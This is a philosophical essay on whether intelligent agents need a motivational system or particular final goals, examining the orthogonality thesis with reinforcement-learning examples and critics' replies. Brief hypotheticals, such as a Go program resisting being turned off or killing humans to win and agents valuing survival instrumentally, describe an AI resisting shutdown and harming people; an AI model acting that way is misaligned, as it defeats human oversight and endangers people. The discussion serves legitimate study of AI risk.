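# Needing a motivational system and needing particular final goals

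## Two claims about motivation and the terms they use

Several neuroscientists, biologists and philosophers have argued that intelligence cannot work without emotion, drives or values. Some conclude that a highly intelligent system could not have just any aim. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the story of a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips as highly unrealistic, because the story separates intelligence from values. That conclusion conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Arguments for that conclusion tend to mix two claims. One is that an effective agent needs some mechanism that makes outcomes matter to it. The other is that this mechanism determines which outcomes matter.

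An agent could know everything relevant to its situation and still rank no outcome above any other. For each thing it could do, it would know what would follow, how probably and how soon. If the building around it caught fire, it could correctly predict what would happen if it left and what would happen if it stayed, but it would have no reason to do either.

David Hume described much the same predicament in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He argued that we use reason to find out what causes what, and that this knowledge cannot concern us "if both the causes and effects be indifferent to us". Immanuel Kant described a more extreme version in a lecture passage that David Chalmers quotes in *Sentience and Moral Status*. The passage is about rational beings who lose the faculty of pleasure and displeasure. Kant thought that however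 much their powers of cognition grew, "everything would be the same to them".

Modern decision theory has the same requirement in its foundations. On the standard view, an agent's beliefs and her desires or values together completely determine what she chooses, though the Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* (2015) describes this view as not uncontroversial. One of Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms for rational choice requires that the agent strictly prefer at least one act to another. *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) explains that this axiom is meant to exclude the trivial case where the agent likes all consequences equally.

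An agent with a flat ranking may still act, though. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a score, the reward function is the rule that assigns the score. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a constant reward function makes all behaviours optimal, so the agent may do anything. They also prove that adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes which behaviour is best. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Only the differences between outcomes guide action, so an agent that values everything equally highly has no more basis for choosing than one that values nothing.

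So the agent in the burning building needs a ranking, but nothing in the case favours a particular one. If it ranked staying above leaving, it would have just as much to act on as if it ranked leaving above staying, and either preference would satisfy Savage's axiom. More generally, any fixed rule for what to do in each situation (a policy) can be made the best one for an agent to follow by awarding one point whenever the agent follows it and nothing when it departs from it. Reward functions cannot, however, produce every complete ranking of policies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a toy world with two states and two actions, and so four policies that involve no chance. Reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible orderings of those policies, but the one-point method can still put any of the four at the top.

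### The terms

A motivational system is whatever in an agent ranks outcomes and turns the ranking into action, whether or not the agent feels anything. In an office worker around noon, it includes her hunger, her preference for soup over a sandwich, and whatever gets her out of the chair. The definition includes that last part because preferences alone don't make anyone act. Bostrom similarly remarks that for an agent to "have" motivations at all, they may need to be integrated with its decision-making processes.

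A final goal, or end, is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Someone who puts on a favourite record, with no further purpose, has hearing the music as a final goal. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps to reach a final goal. Bostrom's example is the tax return, which people file to avoid trouble that would get in the way of the things they really want. Hume's is a merchant who wants to know the sum of his accounts so that he can pay his debt and go to market. Hume also gave a way to tell the two kinds of goal apart. A person who wants something only as a means becomes indifferent to it once she finds out that it does not produce the result. A taxpayer who became convinced that nobody collects or checks the forms would no longer want to fill one in, whereas her wish to hear a favourite record does not depend on a belief about what hearing it will lead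 to.

In this debate, intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A commuter uses it when she hears that her line is closed and works out another way home. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define intelligence more broadly, as four properties: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience. Their definition makes "intelligence needs motivation" true by stipulation. On the narrower definition, it is a real claim about how agents work, because one can at least conceive of an agent that is very good at finding means to ends but never uses that skill.

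Affect covers bodily or felt states of good and bad, such as the pain of a burnt hand, hunger, fear, or the pleasure of sitting down after a long walk. Some writers use the word more broadly. In *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, the philosopher Aaron Sloman (2004) also includes desires, preferences, attitudes and values. The narrow sense is more useful here because one of the disputed questions is whether a preference needs any feeling behind it.

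### The claims and their logical form

The mechanism claim is that every effective agent, meaning one that reliably gets things done across a variety of situations, needs some motivational system. The content claim is that every effective agent must have certain particular final goals. The partial-content claim falls between these two. It holds that a working motivational system must include some particular drives, but that these leave its other ends open. For example, someone might hold that no agent can learn much without curiosity, but accept that a curious agent could devote itself to collecting stamps or making paperclips.

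To compare the first two, it helps to state both in terms of ends. A motivational system that works supplies at least one, since an agent that wants means needs something for them to be means to. Let x stand for any possible effective agent, g for any end, and H(x, g) for "x has g as a final goal". Then:

- Mechanism claim: for every effective agent there is some end it has. In symbols, ∀x ∃g H(x, g).
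- Content claim: there is some end that every effective agent has. In symbols, ∃g ∀x H(x, g).

The same words appear in both, in a different order, and the order makes all the difference. Suppose there are just three effective agents. One wants to finish a cathedral, one wants to prove theorems, and one wants to win at chess, and none of them wants anything else for its own sake. Each has an end, so the mechanism claim is true. No end belongs to all three, so the content claim is false. Since the first can be true while the second is false, the second does not follow from it. Every letter in a sorting office has an address on it, and nobody infers that there is one address on all the letters. (Logicians call the mistake a quantifier shift.)

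The content claim does entail the mechanism claim, because if there is an end that all effective agents have, then each of them has an end. Learning for certain that the mechanism claim is true therefore multiplies the probability of the content claim by one over the mechanism claim's prior probability. Someone who was 90% sure of the mechanism claim and gave the content claim 9% should raise the 9% to 10% after a conclusive proof of the mechanism claim. Most people who think about the burning building are already close to sure that an agent needs some ranking, so the proof should hardly change their confidence in the content claim.

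The content claim and the partial-content claim both put one drive, or a few, in every agent, so the symbols do not distinguish them. They differ in how much the shared part rules out. Shared ends count seriously against the orthogonality thesis only if they exclude many others. A universal taste for novelty that is compatible with a passion for paperclips, for example, does not exclude much.

It also matters that x covers possible agents as well as actual ones. Every capable animal on Earth has to eat, and most make some effort to stay alive, so a survey of animals would make the content claim look well supported. Ma and Narayanan object to this kind of survey in the case of bodies, arguing that we cannot conclude that intelligence requires an organism from the fact that all existing intelligent agents are living organisms. They treat survival as one difficult, long-running goal in a demanding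 environment, and think that a sufficiently complex goal of another kind could play the same role.

### Three strengths of the mechanism claim

People who say that intelligence needs emotion may mean any of three things, and they are far apart.

Ma and Narayanan defend the most modest version of the claim, that an agent needs some kind of evaluation. They say that goal-driven action needs an order of better and worse, and that a purely predictive model treats its symbols as having no such order. They require nothing more than this, since they regard affect and consciousness as properties of human intelligence in particular, and they allow that an "uncaring computer algorithm" could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively.

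A more demanding version is that evaluation has to take the form of bodily or felt affect. Kant's thought experiment assumes something like this, since he takes away pleasure and displeasure and supposes that all preference goes with them. Chalmers disagrees. He imagines "philosophical Vulcans", conscious beings who feel no pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering, but who may still want to advance science because they judge it important. He adds that much of what ordinary people do brings them no pleasure either. Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, holds that to feel a desire for something is to feel pleasure at the thought of having it, or displeasure at the thought of going without it. Yet he accepts that a person can consciously judge a thing good without any such feeling. The dispute then depends on whether such a judgement can move anyone to act. If it can, a Vulcan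 has a motivational system, whether or not we call its motivation "desire". Hume, whom people often quote in support of feeling, leaves room for this, because he thought that some passions are calm, produce little emotion, and are better known by their effects than by how they feel.

The most demanding version of the claim is that an agent needs emotions like ours, such as fear, anger, affection and grief. An agent could have pleasure and pain but lack most of these emotions.

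People often use evidence for one of the weaker versions to support a stronger one. Sloman complained two decades ago that people who argue that intelligence needs emotions are sometimes merely defending the truism that action needs motivation and that choosing between options needs preferences. If "emotion" covers every goal and preference, the claim is empty. If it means states in which one part of a mind interrupts or disrupts another, as in panic, he thinks the claim is false, because such states can get in the way of sensible decisions. In 1981 he and Monica Croucher argued that a robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world would need mechanisms that make emotional states possible, such as an alarm that interrupts its other activities. Readers mistook this for the stronger claim that intelligence requires the emotions themselves, which does not follow, because emotions could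 be a side effect of those mechanisms that intelligence does not need.

Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview with the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, shows how easily the versions are confused. Sutskever recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion through brain damage and then took hours to decide which socks to wear. (The neurologist Antonio Damasio made such patients famous.) He wondered what this implies about the role of built-in emotions in making a person a viable agent, and likened emotions to a value function, which in reinforcement learning is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. But he also said that, in training AI systems, anything one can do with a value function one can do without it, only more slowly. If the comparison holds, the patient's case is evidence that a quick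 running estimate of how things are going is extremely useful. Showing that an agent must have human emotions, or any feelings, would take much more evidence.

The differences in strength also matter for the content claim, because the stronger versions include some particular ends. A bare ranking can put anything at the top, but an agent with anything much like human fear wants to get away from danger, and one with anything like affection wants some other creature to do well. Someone who moves from evidence that agents need evaluation to the conclusion that they need emotions like ours has therefore assumed particular ends without arguing for them.

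### What would count as evidence

To support the mechanism claim, an experimenter has to show that agents fail when she removes their valuation but leaves their knowledge and ability to plan intact. One success or failure is not enough evidence, because an agent with a constant reward may do anything, as Amin and Singh note, and could by chance do exactly what an agent with real preferences would have done. Stronger versions of the claim require more selective removals. To show that felt affect is necessary, she would have to remove the feeling, leave the ranking in place, and find that the agent still fails. To show that human-like emotions are necessary, she would have to remove fear or anger, leave plain pleasure and pain, and again find that the agent fails.

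The content claim needs a different test, one that shows agents failing when someone changes their ends but leaves their valuation intact. Dung similarly says in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that undermining the orthogonality thesis requires showing that specific final goals are a precondition for having or learning certain problem-solving abilities. An experimenter has to judge the agent by the ends it now has. For example, a chess program retrained to lose as fast as it can may be playing very well by its new standard, even though it would score badly on wins.

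Dung thinks reinforcement learning already gives some reason to expect agents to pass, because one can train a system to optimise almost any reward function very well, provided the rewards are not too rare. He leaves open whether this extends to the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks, which might need a narrower set of rewards.

One effective agent with no valuation at all would refute the mechanism claim. One effective agent that does not care about its own survival would not refute the content claim, because a defender could propose a different universal end. Two effective agents with no final goal in common would refute it. If the partial-content claim is true, an experimenter can swap most of an agent's ends without harm, but removing one particular drive, such as curiosity, will cripple the agent every time.

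## What the orthogonality thesis denies

A finding about motivation counts against the orthogonality thesis only if the thesis rules it out. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where every point represents a logically possible agent. A highly intelligent agent could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and so could a much less intelligent one.

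An agent without goals has no place on this graph, because each point needs a position on both axes. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, which defends a narrower version of the thesis, Stuart Armstrong notes that he has to assume the agent has goals. His rough test is that an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals.

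Bostrom's remark about integrating motivations with decision processes goes a little further, and he adds that this takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. A robot might carry a file that reads "make paperclips", but if its planner never uses the file, the robot does not want paperclips. This is very close to the mechanism claim, so a proof that every effective agent needs a motivational system would confirm something Bostrom had already allowed for, but he denies that an agent's intelligence determines what it wants.

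### The exceptions

Bostrom concedes that a very unintelligent system may be unable to have very complex motivations, because these take a lot of memory. He also concedes that an intelligent mind may not stay intelligent for long if it can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid. And he says a combination of intelligence and goals can be logically possible without being easy to build, even for people who already know how to build the intelligent part.

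*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) argues that these exceptions defeat the thesis as Bostrom words it. The essay compares his 2012 paper with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which keeps the thesis but no longer calls the constraints "weak". It correctly points out that vast numbers of goals are too complex for vast numbers of agents, and that many others would undermine themselves. An agent with n bits to store its goal can have at most 2ⁿ of the infinitely many possible goals. But even 100 bits allow for about 10³⁰ goals, and a limit on length does not favour kindness over making paperclips. The essay ends by accepting that final goals could vary much more among possible intelligences than our experience of people and animals suggests, which is most of what Bostrom's argument requires.

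Armstrong agrees that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". One of his counterexamples is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. A reasoner's Gödel statement is, roughly, a truth that the reasoner cannot prove, so the agent could no longer succeed if it became that version. Other goals would cripple any agent, such as a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years to check. He therefore defends a restricted version of the thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goals, as long as the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence. This version still allows impossible goals, such as disproving a basic rule of classical logic. Armstrong remarks that mathematicians have occasionally tried something equivalent.

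He first argues for this version in the case of ideal agents. One can turn any measurable goal into a reward signal, and AIXI, a mathematically defined agent that no real computer could run, pursues whatever signal it receives about as well as anything could. For agents that people could build, he says his arguments make the thesis more likely but don't prove it, and he makes only the weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals.

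According to Armstrong, a critic would also have to believe that there is some feasible goal that no efficient agent in the real world could have. No pattern of rewards could train an efficient agent to pursue it, and no evolutionary pressure could produce one. Even a rich human society that badly wanted to achieve the goal would be unable to, which Armstrong thinks runs against everything we know about human nature. This last point is weaker than it looks, because the people in that society would still be hungry, curious and afraid, and those drives might be part of what made them effective. The example shows that an intelligent system can serve almost any goal, but it leaves open whether an agent could be just as effective if it had that goal and no other.

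### Whether beliefs can motivate

According to the Humean theory of motivation, beliefs move someone to act only in combination with a desire. Bostrom uses the theory to answer a possible objection to his thesis, that enough intelligence would lead to certain beliefs, perhaps about what is good, and that these beliefs would necessarily motivate the agent. If Hume was right, no belief can motivate an agent without a desire.

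The need for desire, if anything, supports Bostrom's thesis, although people who say that pure reason would leave us sitting in a burning building often mean it as an objection. If knowledge does not motivate anyone by itself, learning more need not give an agent new final goals.

Bostrom does not want to depend on Hume, so he describes three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override those beliefs, as a gambler's wish to keep playing can override her belief that she should stop. An agent might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Or its designers might build it so differently from us that nothing in it clearly corresponds to beliefs and desires, and still be able to make it pursue any goal they chose. Bostrom does not show that any of these is possible, but he needs only one of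 them to be.

Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in any richer sense. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except those that fall on a future Tuesday, to which he is indifferent. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man might still be very good at scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean that kind of skill.

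Some critics think that intelligence would still lead to morality. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that an AI able to take over the world would have to work out mathematical facts, and that it could work out moral facts too. Dung replies that a superintelligence might give the best answers in the world to moral questions without caring about any of them. Strong internalists in ethics hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it. Dung thinks that even strong internalism would not help the critics, because it is a view about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine declared that killing is wrong while turning everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist would conclude that it had not made a genuine moral judgement, but the machine would be just as dangerous.

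### Possible, easy and likely

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article, contrasts the thesis with "inevitablist" views, which hold that an AI will end up with a certain goal whatever its designers do. One such view is that every AI will pursue only its own survival as a final goal. Another is that an AI built to make paperclips would reflect on its goal, find it stupid, and come to value all sapient life instead. Either view would be false if even one possible agent did otherwise. On Arbital's account, the thesis therefore concerns the whole range of possible designs, and it can be true even if some designs can have only certain goals. For example, one computable relative of AIXI can care only about its sensory inputs.

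Arbital distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, that for any goal one can feasibly work towards there is some possible agent that pursues it, from a strong form, that pursuing it for its own sake involves no extra difficulty. The article asks us to imagine that aliens offer a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. An agent that simply wanted paperclips would face the same practical questions, so it should be able to answer them at least as well. The strong form would be false if such an agent needed a blind spot to keep it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and the blind spot made it less intelligent than someone who was only in it for the money. (The people working for the aliens, like the members of Armstrong's society, would also bring their other drives to the job.)

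In a comment on the article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said that the 99% confidence some readers had put in the claim was much too high. He thought so even for a weaker version, in which the agent has to be only half as efficient as its rivals, though he would call that version very likely. He also thought that if the thesis failed, human values were much more likely than making paperclips to be a goal an AI couldn't have. An AI restricted to certain goals might be unable to have the ones we would want it to have, although critics often assume that the thesis's failure would be good news.

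*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses "strong" and "weak" for a different distinction. Its strong thesis is that in any environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. Its weak thesis is that for more or less any combination of intelligence level and final goal, there is some environment in which the two are compatible. The paper argues only against the strong thesis, using examples from game theory. In one, an AI wants Alice to be nice to it and promises her a reward if she is. Alice foresees that once she has been nice, the AI will have no reason to give her the reward, so she is mean. If the AI could visibly rewrite its goals so that it disliked breaking promises in itself, she would trust it, and it would do better even by its original goals.

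They suggest that, among many evenly matched rivals, this rewriting could go on until all the survivors had almost the same goals. An AI much more powerful than everyone around it would have no such reason to change its goals. In this story, the shared goals come from competition, and intelligence matters because it helps an AI see which changes would help it compete.

None of these versions is about how often intelligent agents will have particular goals. Violins can be any colour, but nearly all are brown, and someone who knew only the first fact could not predict the second. The word "orthogonal" probably makes this easier to miss, since people also use it to mean "uncorrelated". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) first summarises the thesis as there being "no intrinsic relationship" between intelligence and final goals, which could suggest that they are uncorrelated.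 It then explains that high intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goals, which is a much weaker claim.

Prominent defenders of the thesis do not use it to predict what AI systems will want. *Orthogonality*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that the thesis has no bearing on how hard it is to create an AI with a given goal, and that any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others. Bostrom thought that we might predict an AI's goals from its designers' intentions or, if the AI was a copy of a human brain, from the motivations of the person copied. He also thought a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values, but he needs separate reasons for that claim because the thesis does not address which goals are easier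 to produce.

Critics usually attack a claim about which goals are likely. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but argues that under realistic training, self-modification and competition, agents that value intelligence and keep their options open will tend to beat agents devoted to a narrow goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that language models absorb human values along with knowledge from the texts they learn from. It says that such a model, asked to design a paperclip factory, would never propose human flesh as a raw material, and concludes that the thesis does not apply to these systems. But if the paper is right about training, that shows what to expect from systems that learn from human writing, and a system built another way could still have quite different goals.

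Dung makes a similar point about the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that moral learning and other kinds of learning may depend on each other. If they do, a superintelligence might be very likely to be moral. That is strictly compatible with the thesis, but it would still weaken the case that AI threatens our existence. Likelihood matters more than possibility to anyone deciding how much to worry about real systems. An earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence* says that a critic can contradict the thesis for superintelligences that people design just by showing that some goals are out of reach, but that people more often argue about whether all such systems would converge on a few goals.

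### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis if "intelligence" means skill at finding means to given ends. They object to its use in an argument that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction. The argument's other premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon say that people who defend this premise have in mind general intelligence like ours, only more of it. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a greater intelligence of the same kind presumably could too. If the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the argument is invalid.

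Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent program whose goal is to win at Go. People who worry about such a program suppose it could realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. To do so, it would have to consider the world beyond the board. Yet the same people suppose it would never conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, other things being equal. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to suppose that the program could reach the first two conclusions but not the third.

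Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that skill at finding means to an end is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, and might sometimes do so, but it would need a standard to compare that goal with another. An AI that wants paperclips would ask which choice leads to more paperclips, so it would nearly always keep the goal it has. An exception would be if a more powerful AI offered it a mountain of paperclips for changing its goal and threatened to destroy it if it refused. The Go program could likewise consider whether keeping promises is better. If "better" means "leads to more wins" and the number of wins is the same either way, the claim is false, and an intelligent program would reject it.

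Häggström admits that part of his argument is circular, because he assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of this kind. The argument would mostly fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would be moved by once it knew them. He is sceptical of this but thinks it deserves some probability. He also mentions Armstrong's suggestion of an intermediate possibility, that the goals of superintelligent agents might drift towards a limited number of end points.

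Häggström has the better argument on whether intelligence determines an agent's final goals. People do revise their goals, but a woman who gives up gambling for her children's sake already cared about them. To show that the ability to reflect leads to a particular final goal, Müller and Cannon would have to identify a standard that every reflective agent must have, or explain how reflection could produce one.

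### Which findings would contradict the thesis

Bostrom's phrase "any final goal" could mean that any goal can be one of an agent's final goals, or that any goal can be its only final goal. His examples fit the second, stricter reading, since he imagines an AI whose "sole fundamental goal" is to count sand. Dung similarly takes the thesis to cover more or less any set of final goals.

The two readings give different results if every intelligent agent needs a certain drive. Suppose there are ten possible final goals and an agent could have any of the 1,023 combinations of one or more. If curiosity has to be among them, only 512 combinations remain. On the stricter reading, this is a serious exception to the thesis. But an agent could still want any of the other nine things, because each of the 511 lost combinations is still available with curiosity added. How much the required drive changes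 the agent's behaviour depends on how strong the drive is. For example, an agent that cares a million times more about paperclips than about novelty is, for most purposes, a paperclip maximiser.

A drive that every agent has only as a means to its other goals would be compatible with both readings. Bostrom expects most agents with long-term goals to try to survive, because they can usually do more for those goals if they still exist. But he holds that designers could build an agent that places no final value on its own survival.

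| Possible finding | What it would contradict |
|---|---|
| Intelligence needs emotion, in the sense of some ranking of outcomes | Nothing. Every version of the thesis is about agents that already have goals. |
| Intelligence needs felt pleasure and pain | Nothing, if an agent could take pleasure in anything at all. If it also had to want pleasure for its own sake, the stricter reading. |
| Intelligence needs emotions like ours | The stricter reading, because every intelligent agent would have some ends in common with us, such as safety. It could still have unusual ends as well. |
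| Intelligence needs curiosity | The stricter reading, if the agent must want knowledge for its own sake. If agents without that desire are possible but less capable, only the claim that pursuing a goal for its own sake involves no extra difficulty. |
| Intelligence needs a survival drive as a final goal | The stricter reading. If survival had to be the agent's only final goal, both readings. If the need arose only among close competitors, just the claim that intelligence and goals combine freely in any environment. |
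| Systems that learn from human writing tend to share human values | Only the claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated in the systems people actually build. |

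## The parts of a motivational system and where its ends come from

Whether a finding about motivation bears on an agent's ends depends on which part of its motivational system the finding concerns. These parts are easy to see in reinforcement learning, because an engineer has to write each one down and can replace one without changing the others. Neuroscientists also use reinforcement learning to model how animals learn what to do.

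In this framework, an agent acts in one situation, or state, then moves to another and receives a number called the reward. Its motivational system has four parts: the reward function, the value function, a learning rule that corrects the value function's estimates from experience, and a rule for choosing actions based on those estimates. For the office worker at noon, food that relieves her hunger is the reward. The canteen door has value because she has learned that it leads to food. If the canteen starts closing on Mondays, her learning rule lowers the door's value on Mondays, and her rule for choosing actions then keeps her at her desk.

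Treating every end as a reward is partly a convention. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the "reward hypothesis" among the field's dogmas. This is the hypothesis that we can think of all goals and purposes as the maximisation of a reward signal. The toy world with two states showed that reward functions can't produce every complete ranking of policies, so the hypothesis may well be false in general. But where an agent has a reward function, we can change it and see what happens.

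### A corridor of five squares

Rewards often arrive several steps after the actions that earn them, so the agent tries to maximise a total called the discounted return:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ is the reward for the step after that, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 at the next step, 0.9 one step later, and 0.81 one step after that. The value of a state s, written V(s), is the agent's estimate of the discounted return it will collect from s onwards.

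After every step the agent can check this estimate against what happened. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In this formula, s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has reached, and r is the reward it received for the step. V(s) is what the agent expected before moving. The first two terms, r + γV(s′), are a better-informed estimate of the same quantity because they include a reward the agent has received. If the error is positive, the step went better than expected and the learning rule raises V(s), typically by a fixed fraction of the error. If the error is negative, the rule lowers V(s).

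In this example, the agent moves along a corridor of five squares, numbered from left to right. It starts on square 3 and can step left or right, and an episode ends when it reaches square 1 or square 5. The only reward is 1, for reaching square 5. γ is 0.9, and the learning rule corrects each value by half the error.

At first every value is 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer either direction. Suppose it happens to walk from 3 to 4 to 5. The last step produces an error of 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, so the value of square 4 rises to 0.5. Square 5 has a value of 0 because no reward can follow once the episode is over. The next time the agent steps from 3 to 4, it receives no reward, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the value of square 3 rises to 0.225. In this way value spreads backwards from the reward to the squares that lead to it.

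Once the agent reliably heads for square 5, the values of squares 2, 3 and 4 settle at 0.81, 0.9 and 1. To choose a direction from square 3, the agent compares 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for going right with 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 for going left, and goes right. The step produces no error, because the 0.9 for going right equals the value of square 3.

We can then change one part at a time.

| Version | Values of squares 2, 3 and 4 | Behaviour from square 3 | Average return |
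|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at square 5 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 | Walks right and arrives in two steps | 0.9 |
| Reward at square 1 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | Walks left and arrives in two steps | 0.9 |
| No reward | 0, 0, 0 | Could do anything, since all options tie | 0 |
| Reward at square 5, learned values removed | None | Moves at random, and reaches square 5 half the time | About 0.38 |

Moving the reward to the other end of the corridor reverses the agent's goal but doesn't change its competence. Its learning rule, discount factor and way of choosing actions stay the same, and none of them favours either end.

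An agent with no reward is like the agent in the burning building. It may know the corridor perfectly, but every temporal-difference error is 0, so it has nothing to learn a preference from. But its possible behaviours tie because the reward is 0, not just because it is constant. If every step earned 1, the agent would do best to pace between the middle squares forever, for a return of 10, because reaching either end would stop the rewards. Amin and Singh's point that a constant reward favours no behaviour holds for agents that go on acting whatever they do, but not for an agent that can end its own episode.

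In the last version the reward is still there, but the agent has no estimates to guide it. It takes four steps on average to reach an end, compared with two for the trained agent, and half the time it reaches the wrong one. The difference grows with distance. If the ends were ten squares from the start, a direct walk would take ten steps and a random one would take 100 on average. If emotions are something like a value function, as Sutskever suggested, losing them could be just as disabling. But the harm from losing them would not show that the reward had to be at square 5.

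The values of the middle squares also pass Hume's test for instrumental goals. If someone removes the reward from square 5, the trained agent's next arrival there produces an error of 0 − 1 = −1, and the value of square 4 drops from 1 to 0.5. After enough unrewarded visits, the agent is indifferent to square 4.

### Set points

In the corridor, an engineer decides what earns a reward, but an animal's brain has to work this out from the state of its body. The standard theory doesn't explain how. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, point out that psychologists risk circularity when they explain behaviour by saying that animals seek reward, because they sometimes define reward as whatever animals seek. Keramati and Gutkin instead define reward by its effect on measurable physiological variables, such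 as temperature and blood glucose.

Each variable has a set point, the level that the body works to keep. The animal's drive is the distance between its current state and its set points, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive. For a single variable at level h with set point h*, and an outcome that changes the level by k, the simplest version is:

reward = |h* − h| − |h* − (h + k)|

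Suppose the level is 5 and a meal raises it by 2. If the set point is 8, the distance to it falls from 3 to 1 and the reward is 2. If the set point is 4, the distance grows from 1 to 3 and the reward is −2. Two animals with these different set points could have the same senses, the same learning rule and the same correct beliefs about what the meal will do to them, yet one would work to get the meal and the other would work to avoid it.

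When there is more than one variable, the drive combines their distances. Keramati and Gutkin show that, with suitable exponents, the formula reproduces several facts about motivation. Food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, and a strong need reduces the reward from anything that doesn't relieve it, which they illustrate by noting that people don't play chess when they're hungry.

Their main mathematical result is that, as long as the discount factor γ is below 1, the behaviour that earns the most discounted reward also minimises the discounted total of deviations from the set points. They compare the animal to someone who has an hour to walk between two points on a hill and wants to spend it as low down as possible. Descending earns reward and climbing is penalised. If the near future counts for more, she goes straight to the bottom and stays there until she has to climb back up. Without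 discounting, the reward for each descent cancels the penalty for an equal climb, so the total depends only on the heights of the two end points, and a route over the summit scores as well as one along the valley.

An agent of this kind can also learn to act before a need arises. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin sought to explain, researchers gave animals daily injections of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, and presented a cue before each one. Over eight days, the temperature drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the cue came without the ethanol and the animals' temperature rose above normal, which suggests that they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent learned to do the same when it could choose between a warming response and doing nothing. Its set point and learning rule were enough to produce a desire to warm up at the cue, so nobody had to add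 that desire separately.

But the reward doesn't always track what the body needs. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin infer that the brain uses taste to estimate how much an outcome will reduce the drive, and bases the reward on this estimate. Saccharin would then be rewarding because its taste leads the brain to expect calories, though it has none.

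Keramati and Gutkin's proof works for any set point, so their theory is not evidence for the content claim, even though every animal it describes wants to keep its body in order. They treat the set points and the exponents in the drive formula as parameters that evolution adjusts. Mammals don't have a temperature set point of 60°C because animals with that set point would have left no descendants. The mathematics also doesn't require the variable to be inside a body. An agent whose only variable was the number of stamps in an album, with a set point of 500, would collect stamps by the same process and would lose reward for acquiring the 501st.

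### Learning the world before having the goal

The agent in the corridor learned its way around while pursuing a reward. Its knowledge may therefore depend on its goal, and an agent with a different goal, or none, might have learned less. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studied an agent that explores first and receives its reward function afterwards.

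In the exploration phase, the agent acts in an unknown environment for a number of episodes and records which actions lead where, without seeing any rewards. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function, perhaps one chosen to make the task as hard as possible, and must produce a good policy from its records alone. Jin and colleagues proved that one set of records can be enough for every reward function at once. With a probability as close to 1 as one likes, the agent's policy for each function will be within a chosen margin ε of the best possible.

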